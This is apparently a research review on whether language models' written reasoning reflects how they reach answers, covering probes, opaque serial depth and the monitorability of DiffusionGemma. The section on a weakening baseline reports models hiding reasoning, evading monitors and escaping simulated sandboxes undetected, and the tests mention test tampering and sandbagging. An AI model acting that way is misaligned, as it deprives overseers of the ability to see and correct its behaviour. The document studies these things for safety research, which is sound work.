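Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models had reached before writing any reasoning. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each question, they recorded the network's activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

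w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

On a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. The table shows how well this measure predicted the final answers of Gemma 2 9B, the largest model.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
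| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did best on tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. One would expect this pattern if the model works out logical deductions as it writes but mostly has the other answers before it starts writing.

The network might contain an answer without using it. To test this, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had got right and added a multiple of w to the activations as the models wrote, pushing the models towards the wrong answer. This flipped more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, for every model and task. The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning stated true premises and drew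 a conclusion that didn't follow.

Those non-sequiturs suggest that a model can reach an answer without using its written reasoning. But the push also acted on the final answer's tokens, so it may simply have changed which word the model chose there. The method had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting misleading reasoning had a larger effect, and on anachronisms it flipped more than half of every model's answers. The probe could predict those answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, so the reasoning can still change an answer that is already present.

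*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. But on difficult science questions, the models' internal answers developed during the reasoning. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier benchmark and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

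In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest survey, testing nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each reasoning step, they converted the network's intermediate activations into token probabilities and treated the answer as settled if the correct one had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Their detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches, and in 58% of these the model kept writing while its internal answer hardly changed.

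A threshold of 0.3 is low because the model could still favour another answer. However, the agreement rate was stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate varied far more between tasks, from 91% for one model on a logic benchmark to 4% for another on a planning benchmark. The categories of mismatch overlap, so 58% is a share of detections, not of all reasoning.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the text written after the answer settled had any effect. Replacing that text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. They also found that reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where the agreement in timing was lowest, although one planning benchmark accounts for much of that association. A model may need its first few steps and then keep writing well after it has the answer.

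Parekh and Goyal trained models to stop writing such text. On a programming benchmark, the share of replies that a probe flagged for containing it fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, whereas penalising length raised the share to 37.4%. Their training improves timing, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps produced the answer.

### Harder problems depend more on the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without the alteration fell across the same three sets of tasks, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

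The type of alteration differed between benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also made numerical changes in a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. These led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the rate for numerical changes in grade-school problems. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of alteration. Yet on that task and two similar ones, changes to the wording led to wrong answers in only 18.6% to 24.2% of cases, so the type of alteration seems to matter too.

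These tests can underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. A model that corrects the altered step has used the text, but its answer stays the same. The tests can also overestimate it, because a model that can barely solve a problem may fail after any disturbance.

### Random tokens in DiffusionGemma's reasoning

Researchers following up on the work of Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on DiffusionGemma. They replaced a share of the tokens in its reasoning with random ones, held the reasoning fixed at every denoising step and let the model produce its answer. They varied the share and measured how often the answer changed. As a control, they also held the model's unaltered reasoning fixed, to separate the effect of the random tokens from that of fixing the text.

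If the random tokens weren't held in place, DiffusionGemma would treat them as ordinary noise and write new reasoning over them.

The problems included counting, hard arithmetic, calculations with several dependent steps, and trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Three language models rated how difficult each problem was. The researchers recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing, taking the median of five runs. On harder problems, the answer settled later and random tokens flipped it more often. The flip rate and the settling time were also correlated with each other.

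The model's uncertainty followed the same pattern. The entropy of the answer tokens fell before that of the reasoning tokens where the answer rarely flipped, but where it flipped often, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled. The sample was small, with one run per problem in this last comparison. There was no matching test on Gemma 4, so the results can't show whether diffusion makes after-the-fact justification more common.

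Replacing reasoning with random tokens is a crude way to alter it. The random tokens resemble an unfinished DiffusionGemma canvas, so the test is closer to Cox and colleagues' test with an ellipsis than to their test with misleading reasoning. It measures whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, but provides little evidence about whether a specific wrong step in the reasoning would change that answer. The model could still carry the missing reasoning from one denoising step to the next through the self-conditioning vectors, unless researchers also hold those fixed.

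Researchers could instead make edits that imply a particular new answer, as *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does with autoregressive models. If a solution calculates 7 × 8 = 56 and then adds 5, changing 56 to 54 should change the final answer from 61 to 59. An answer of 59 would show that the model used the altered number, whereas an answer of 12 might only show that the edit had disrupted its computation. This test would help interpret the DiffusionGemma result, since answers to hard problems may change more often simply because they are less stable.

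### What follows if the answer came first

In a plain masked model such as LLaDA, a reasoning token that commits after the answer can't have helped produce it, because each pass receives only the prompt, the tokens already committed and the blanks. In the competition mathematics test by Yeom and colleagues, 77% of LLaDA's reasoning tokens committed after the answer on a canvas of 512 positions. These tokens may still describe the computation accurately, just as a person can do a sum mentally and then write out the steps.

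This argument is weaker for DiffusionGemma, because its drafts can influence later steps. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first. At step 4 its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8. Suppose that in another run the answer settled when the draft already contained the roots, 20 and about 28.3, but the wording around them kept changing for several more steps. Most of the reasoning would then be committed after the answer, even though the answer depended on an earlier draft of it.

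A draft can influence the result through a token that is missing from the finished text. In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" instead of the last digit whenever a term ended in 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

Engels and colleagues suggest that if a model reaches its answer in one step and then spends many more on a convincing explanation, it probably used a shallow shortcut. This is most plausible when the answer settles in the first step, because the model has no draft to rely on yet. An answer that settles later, but still before the explanation is finished, is weaker evidence of a shortcut. The model can also settle on a wrong answer before its reasoning is complete and then fail to revise it, which may make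 the final text look like a deliberate justification.

An answer may also be partly settled while it is still blank. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) had Dream, LLaDA and a related model, iLLaDA, answer 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts. The relevant facts appeared only at step 20 of 32, after the models had chosen their answers. At step 24, the researchers either left the text unchanged, blanked the answer, or blanked both the answer and the reasoning.

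| Text turned back into blanks | Accuracy with the correct facts |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Answer only | 55.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 96.7% |

When only the answer was cleared, the old reasoning often led the model back to its old answer. When the reasoning was cleared too, the model followed whichever facts were present. If those facts were false, 90.0% of the time it gave the wrong answer they implied. On 100 questions that required short written answers, clearing the reasoning as well still helped LLaDA by 46 points and iLLaDA by 63, after allowing for the effect of rewriting alone, but it helped Dream by only 1 point.

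Liao and Li also swapped reasoning between runs that had received opposite facts. This moved answers 28.3 points further towards the one the inserted reasoning supported than shuffling the same tokens did, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its words. But no small group of tokens accounted for the whole effect. In a related test, the best partial clearing reached 70% accuracy, compared with 99% for clearing everything. A test that alters one step could therefore miss influence spread across many steps.

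The multiple-choice result also shows a general problem with causal tests. The models had already chosen their answers by step 20, and some of the reasoning may have been written to fit them. Yet when the answer was blank, the models could still recover it from that reasoning. If changing the finished reasoning changes the answer, that shows the text can produce the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer first arose this way.

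### Denoising records and ordinary transcripts

In the usual format, an autoregressive model prints its reasoning before its answer even if it settled on the answer early, so researchers need other methods to detect this. One is to stop the model after each reasoning step and make it answer. Parekh and Goyal define the commitment point as the first step at which this gives the correct answer. If that is step 4 of 10, the six later steps count as unnecessary. Under this definition, a model that settles early on a wrong answer has no commitment point. Telling the model to stop could also change its answer.

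A record of denoising steps shows when the answer settled, including when the answer is wrong, without interrupting the model. If the record also stores the leading predictions, researchers can check whether the key intermediate results appeared before the answer, even if their final wording came later. In a plain masked model, the record can prove that certain printed words did not contribute to the answer, which an ordinary transcript can't do. This helps researchers find suspicious cases, but showing that the reasoning produced the answer still requires an intervention on either kind of model.

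The advantage also shrinks when DiffusionGemma's reasoning is long, because most of the reasoning is fixed before the model starts the canvas containing the answer. The denoising record will show the reasoning settling before the answer, as an autoregressive transcript would, even if the answer was present in the network from the beginning. Detecting that early answer would again require a probe, or stopping the model early and asking for it.

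## How much computation happens between readable states

A record of denoising steps shows when an answer settled, but not what the network computed between saved states. An autoregressive model makes only one pass through the network between readable states, because every pass ends in a token that people can read. A diffusion model may make a dozen or more passes before it finishes a canvas. These passes could form one long unreadable stretch or many short ones, depending on whether people can read what the model carries from each step to the next.

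### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all current language models, including the diffusion models described so far, are transformers. A transformer processes text in a fixed series of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Through attention, the computation at one position can also use results from other positions, but only from lower layers. Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers. An autoregressive model can use a result from the top layer at the bottom only by writing a token, which the next pass reads. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of the intermediate results as text.

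Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. They break the network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs, such as one addition or one multiplication, and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the length. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two additions can happen side by side before a third combines their results. They count operations rather than layers because some layers do more than others and new designs may not have clear layers.

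Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply an activation function (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply an activation function (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
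| Whole network | | 9 |

Now suppose the network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input:

x → (9 operations) → y₁ → (9 operations) → y₂ → (9 operations) → y₃

If people can't read y₁ and y₂, the longest unreadable path has 27 operations. If they can, it has 9, although the network does exactly the same calculation. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable state:

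opaque serial depth = maxᵤ Depth(fᵤ),

where u is any readable state and fᵤ is the function that computes it from the readable states before it. Strictly, the depth of a function is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so published figures are upper bounds.

For a standard transformer, the depth barely depends on the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the bound is 4,490. A long chain of thought adds many passes through the model, but each ends in a readable token. If the model fed its internal activations back in place of tokens, 1,000 steps of reasoning would make the depth about 1,000 times as large.

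Opaque serial depth measures how much unreadable reasoning a model could do, and the model may do much less. A reader also can't tell from a readable state alone how the model reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose first draft contains "The answer is 8" and whose second contains "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model's best guess changed, but would need to investigate further to find out why.

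### What three designs carry forward

Plain masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream carry only tokens and blanks from one step to the next. Rozonoyer, Minniti and colleagues (2026) call this a "hard reset" in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*. At every step, the network computes detailed activations for each blank, discards them, and starts the next step from the partly filled text. If the tokens count as readable, the opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass, however many steps the model takes.

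DiffusionGemma also carries forward the self-conditioning vectors, one for each position on the canvas. The vector at position i is a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by probability:

sᵢ = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · e(v).

Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. The term pᵢ(v) is the probability the model has just given v at position i, after the sampler has sharpened the distribution. If the model gives "8" a probability of 70% and "9" a probability of 30%, the vector is 0.7 · e(8) + 0.3 · e(9). A small extra network processes the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas. The vector carries more information than a single token could, because it reflects the alternatives and their probabilities.

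Relay, the method that Rozonoyer and colleagues propose, removes the hard reset from masked diffusion by carrying forward the activations of the network's last layer:

hₖ₊₁ = f(Emb(xₖ) + R(hₖ)).

At step k, xₖ is the partly filled text, Emb turns its tokens into embeddings, hₖ holds the activations from the previous step, R is a small module that prepares them for reuse, and f is the main network. The model also converts the new activations into token probabilities, which people can read as its predictions. But training covers two steps at a time and adjusts what the first step passes on to improve the second step's predictions. It therefore rewards passing on any information that helps, even if people can't recognise it in the most probable tokens.

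Carrying activations forward helped a great deal on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Rozonoyer and colleagues trained four versions of a model with about 7 million parameters:

| Training | Puzzles solved | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masked diffusion | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Practice with the positions the sampler would choose | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| The same, with activations carried forward | 58.4% | 7.6 |
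| Full Relay, which also trains the activations to help the next step | 62.7% | 7.4 |

In this table, carrying the activations forward added about 20 points, while training them to be useful added only about 4. *Learned Relay Representations*, the team's companion post, nevertheless calls that training "the dominant effect".

The gains were less consistent in programming. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Fast-dLLM v2. On HumanEval, Relay scored 42.1% with an average of 88 passes, compared with 38.4% and 131 passes for ordinary fine-tuning. But the second training method in the table, which carries nothing forward, scored 42.7% with 118 passes, so the activations saved passes without improving accuracy. On MBPP, the two methods had the same accuracy, and Relay needed slightly more passes. It is still unknown what the activations contain and whether probes could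 read it.

### DiffusionGemma's depth

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma and its autoregressive counterpart for a context of 256,000 tokens. They did the DiffusionGemma calculation twice, once treating the self-conditioning vectors as unreadable and once treating them as readable:

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
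| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable vectors, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row is for all 48 steps, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16. Engels and colleagues estimate that stopping early cuts the depth to about a third. The two DiffusionGemma figures fit a fixed depth of 11,136 plus 12,435 per step. On that basis, 12 steps would give a depth of about 160,000 and 16 steps about 210,000, or 7.6 to 9.9 times that of Gemma 4.

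The ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. The same calculation gives a depth of only 13,750 for the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters. The 26-billion-parameter model that became DiffusionGemma has a greater depth partly because the software counts the sorting that sends tokens to its specialised subnetworks. This sorting is only for efficiency and contributes nothing to the model's reasoning.

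The unreadable stretch can't extend beyond one canvas, because DiffusionGemma starts each new canvas with all the self-conditioning vectors set to zero. An autoregressive model returns to text after every token, but it makes 256 passes to write what DiffusionGemma writes in 12 to 16. If the vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma has longer unreadable stretches than an autoregressive model, but it still takes far fewer sequential steps in total.

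### Can people read the vectors?

Because the vectors are mixtures of token embeddings, Engels and colleagues could test whether the model needs more than a short list of tokens at each position. They kept the eight most probable tokens in one version of the test, and every token with a probability of at least 3% in the other. They left the probabilities of those tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

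Suppose a position has "8" at 70%, "9" at 25% and "7" at 2%, and other tokens share the remaining 3%. The 3% rule keeps "8" and "9" and spreads the other 5% over about 262,000 tokens. The input to the next step still shows how much probability was left over, but not which tokens had it.

With either limit, the model matched the unmodified model's scores on benchmarks in programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Stricter limits tended to lower its scores. Most of the detail in the vectors therefore seems unnecessary for these tasks, although it could matter for a few problems without noticeably changing the average score.

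A short list is only useful to a reader if the tokens on it make sense. Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from real users, with all 48 steps and up to four canvases. They then checked whether each token on the lists matched the final text. A token counted as explained in any of these cases:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was a final token up to ten positions away, which suggests that the model knew the word but not yet where to put it.
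- It was similar in meaning to one of those tokens, judged by whether it was among the 50 nearest embeddings.

With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. With the top eight tokens, many were unexplained, especially late in the run, when the model is usually almost certain of one token and the other seven are improbable. Those seven may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry information. The result with the 3% limit is better evidence because that limit removes the improbable tokens without lowering the scores.

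The test for an explained token is lenient because up to 21 final tokens, each with 50 neighbours, can cover more than 1,000 tokens, and common words such as "the" will often match by chance.

Lists for separate positions also don't show which tokens belong together. If a model's predictions were split between "New York" and "Los Angeles", the lists alone wouldn't rule out "New Angeles". Engels and colleagues saw a similar mixture when DiffusionGemma counted the square numbers between 400 and 800. At step 3, its predictions combined two versions of the reply in roughly equal parts, one with the two-digit answer 12 and one with a one-digit answer, which put every later word one position earlier. They call this "sequence smearing". In their examples, the mixture helped the model work out spacing, and they found no convincing case of it combining two replies with clearly different meanings.

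The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites this work by Engels and colleagues as showing that the model keeps its "algorithmic transparency", but they claim less than that. They distinguish understanding a model's intermediate states from understanding the process that connects them, and their evidence that the vectors are readable concerns only the states. They consider the process harder to follow in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones.

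### Keeping only the top token

The test that put random tokens into DiffusionGemma's reasoning was also repeated with shorter lists. The restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer, which suggested that the lower scores came from the sampler rather than from losing information the model needed to solve the problem.

They therefore made the sampler more conservative by raising the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96, lowering the entropy budget for accepting tokens from 0.1 to 0.02, and sharpening the probabilities less. This largely prevented the repetition, and the model then performed well with only the top token at each position.

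The result strengthens the case that DiffusionGemma doesn't depend on hidden detail in its vectors, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use that detail under its normal settings. With up to twice as many steps, the model has more chances to recompute what the shorter list left out.

### Cases where the second choice matters

The same researchers then looked for tasks where the less likely tokens affect the result. In the first, they asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it consistently chose G and J. Partway through the run, the researchers raised the probability of H for the first letter but kept G most likely. One step later, the model's leading answer for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. A reader who saw only the top tokens would still have seen G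 as the first letter, which doesn't explain the change.

Adding probability to several letters at once raised the probability of all the matching answers more often than chance would predict. The model can therefore shift several candidate letters through the alphabet in parallel. However, a fixed shift may be unusually easy to do this way, because the network could apply the same simple operation to the whole mixture of letters. The researchers found no significant effect when the task involved multiplication or absolute values.

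These changes were artificial, so they don't show that the model uses its second choices on its own. A second experiment showed that it does. The researchers asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are the same in reverse order. For the first few steps, the leading text was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Meanwhile, "All for one and one for all" gained probability and eventually replaced it. Removing the second sentence's tokens from the vectors partway through could prevent the switch.

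Only the second sentence is a palindrome, so the model used information that wasn't in its leading text to move from a wrong answer to a right one. This also comes close to the case Engels and colleagues looked for, in which the model considers two replies with different meanings. But the information was a competing sentence in ordinary words, and a reader with the full list of probabilities could have anticipated the change. The researchers found no case in which the vectors held a complex calculation that people couldn't read.

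### A rule based on design

These experiments test whether people can read one model's vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest judging a state's readability by what training pushed it to become. A state that training pushed to imitate human text should be readable, unless other training goals were strong enough to change it. By this standard, they rank the intermediate drafts of a typical diffusion model above a reasoning model's chain of thought, because diffusion training usually compares the result of a single step with real text, while reasoning models also learn to write whatever leads to a correct answer.

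They also count mixtures of tokens as readable, but their example is a model that uses mixtures only when generating text and was not specially trained to use them. DiffusionGemma was trained to use its vectors, and its reinforcement learning stage rewarded good final answers reached in fewer steps. Relay is further from this favourable case, because its training is designed to make one step's activations useful to the next.

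Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take a stricter approach. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they want a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They count a state as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
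- It contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training, or that have a clear meaning of their own, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that training must not backpropagate through the state to make it more useful to later computation, since this could give the state a meaning that people don't recognise. Relay is trained with this kind of backpropagation.

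The rule deliberately excludes mixtures of tokens, such as a probability distribution or a weighted sum of embeddings, because the model never saw such outputs when it learned to imitate text. Even an average of the embeddings of several sampled tokens is excluded. Among the diffusion models named in the appendix, LLaDA and Dream pass because they carry only tokens and blanks from one step to the next. DiffusionGemma doesn't pass, so its depth includes every denoising step on a canvas.

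Sheffield and colleagues know of the evidence that people can often read DiffusionGemma's vectors. They think research on reading such vectors is worthwhile, but they doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expect it to work less well on larger models.

Their depth figures aren't directly comparable with those for DiffusionGemma, because the researchers count more work as a single elementary operation. They calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand. Their measure can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, has an unusually high depth partly because it repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers. The researchers call this a flaw in their definition, since such a small calculation couldn't contain dangerous reasoning.

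### What turns on the choice

| Design | Carried forward besides tokens | Depth if people can read the state in practice | Depth under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and Dream | Nothing | One pass | One pass |
| DiffusionGemma | Mixtures of token embeddings | About one pass | All passes on a canvas |
| Relay | Last-layer activations | Unknown | All passes in a run or block |

Depending on this choice, DiffusionGemma's depth is either about the same as Gemma 4's or, at its usual number of steps, eight to ten times as large. The model's weights and replies are the same either way. The experiments support the lower figure for the current model, and Engels and colleagues also found that monitors do about as well with its text as with Gemma 4's. But they warn that the result may depend on how Google DeepMind trained this model. More reinforcement learning could change what the vectors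 contain even if the architecture stayed the same, and researchers would have to repeat the tests to detect the change.

The stricter rule doesn't depend on such tests, so it is more useful for deciding what to build or comparing designs before training, but less useful for judging a finished model. It treats DiffusionGemma's vectors like Relay's activations, although researchers have shown that they can reduce DiffusionGemma's vectors to a few ordinary words and haven't tested Relay's activations. Even a DiffusionGemma that carried forward only its top tokens might fail the rule, because the model adds their embeddings to those of the tokens on the canvas, and the rule excludes sums of embeddings. The rule can also be too loose, because it counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, as long as the model still writes in ordinary tokens.

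The two approaches agree on LLaDA and Dream, but this doesn't guarantee that people could follow the models' reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will be harder to read than autoregressive ones, because they work on the whole text at once and their drafts may look garbled. They therefore describe a possible extra condition limiting how much text a model can produce in one pass, where a sentence would be acceptable but 10,000 tokens would be worrying. Under that condition, a masked model that writes in blocks of 32 tokens would probably still count as readable after each pass, but one that fills thousands of positions together might not, even though it carries only words and blanks from one pass to the next.

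## What a monitor can learn from the final text and the intermediate drafts

Opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read a model's intermediate states, but people may still learn little from the states they can read. A draft in plain English doesn't show why the next draft differs from it. Someone who could explain every change might still overlook the one sentence that reveals cheating.

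Engels and colleagues therefore treat three properties separately. Variable transparency means that people can understand snapshots of a model's computation, and algorithmic transparency means they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Monitorability is more practical. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice, the monitor is often another language model.

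*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. Suppose a model decides at once to cheat on a programming task and then writes three paragraphs weighing the idea. The paragraphs misrepresent how it decided, but a monitor can still detect the cheating by reading them. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that monitoring fails if a model reasons in a form the monitor can't read or doesn't write its reasoning down.

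### How the tests work

Engels and colleagues used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). The tests are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and measure whether its behaviour changes. The monitor has to tell that the hint had an influence.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few known routes to a solution. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find evidence of one of those routes.
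- Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the result reveals something about the model's behaviour. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor has to notice.

The score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses their geometric mean, called the g-mean, while Engels and colleagues report its square:

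g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and 10% of those it shouldn't has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a low score above zero may be no better than guessing. Process tests measure only sensitivity. In these tests, a right answer implies that the model used some valid route, so there are no cases in which the monitor should find nothing.

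Intervention tests also can't identify which answers a hint caused, only the minimum share it caused. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time, and 60% of the time when the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The hint must then account for at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the B answers given with the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least that share of those answers. They also drop questions on which the hint has too little effect to measure.

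### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

On these tests, Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4. The monitor read each model's full chain of thought and final output, but none of DiffusionGemma's intermediate drafts.

DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma might have scored higher if its reasoning had been as long as Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for the difference in length because developers can't set how long either model reasons.

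Gaps in the comparison also make it less reassuring. Engels and colleagues left out five intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in its input. One of the five was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They also had no result for outcome-property tests. The only such dataset with open access gives the model unreliable tools, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so the monitor had nothing to catch. The comparison therefore shows that a monitor can find out what influenced DiffusionGemma's answers and how it solved problems, but it contains no example of a monitor catching the model doing something wrong.

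The two scores may also be based on partly different questions if the filter for weak hints ran separately for each model, as it did in the original tests.

The main caveat is that the responses ran over many canvases, so most of the reasoning the monitor read was in left-to-right order. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower. Testing this would require problems that the model can reason through in fewer than 256 tokens but that still give it something to reveal. A future model with a canvas of several thousand tokens could do all its reasoning in one canvas, and the existing result would be weak evidence of how monitorable that model is.

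### A weakening baseline

The strongest autoregressive models are becoming harder to monitor, so even an exact match with an autoregressive model would be less reassuring than it was a year ago. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on frontier models before their release. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings for a wider audience.

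According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

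Another test used a monitor that was shown only the model's actions, not its reasoning. Models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

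According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable, but calls the measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* supports that caution, since it found across 12 models that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test.

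draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. The change is already visible in a released product. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says it didn't intend.

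None of these causes depends on the order of writing, so diffusion models would probably face them too. Engels and colleagues list reasoning without text and control over text as abilities still to be measured in DiffusionGemma. The first will be awkward to define, because DiffusionGemma can work things out in drafts that don't appear in the finished answer.

### What the drafts contain

Engels and colleagues built a viewer that displays DiffusionGemma's leading predictions at every position after every step, and used it to follow individual replies. Some of what they found is easy to read. When they asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences, the model knew roughly how long its reply would be after a single pass, before it had settled on the words. It gave nearly all the probability to padding at every position beyond 55, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the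 probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

E[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

If the model gave padding a probability of 0% at the first 45 positions, 50% at the next ten and 100% after that, the expected length would be 45 + 5 = 50 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate was accurate after one pass and almost perfect two steps later.

DiffusionGemma also wrote programs out of order. For a function that searches a list of numbers, it first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the central loop, and only then the variables and comments that appear above the loop in the finished program. The researchers saw this pattern in many programming replies. It matters to a monitor because the comments described code the model had already written, even though their position above the code makes them look like a plan.

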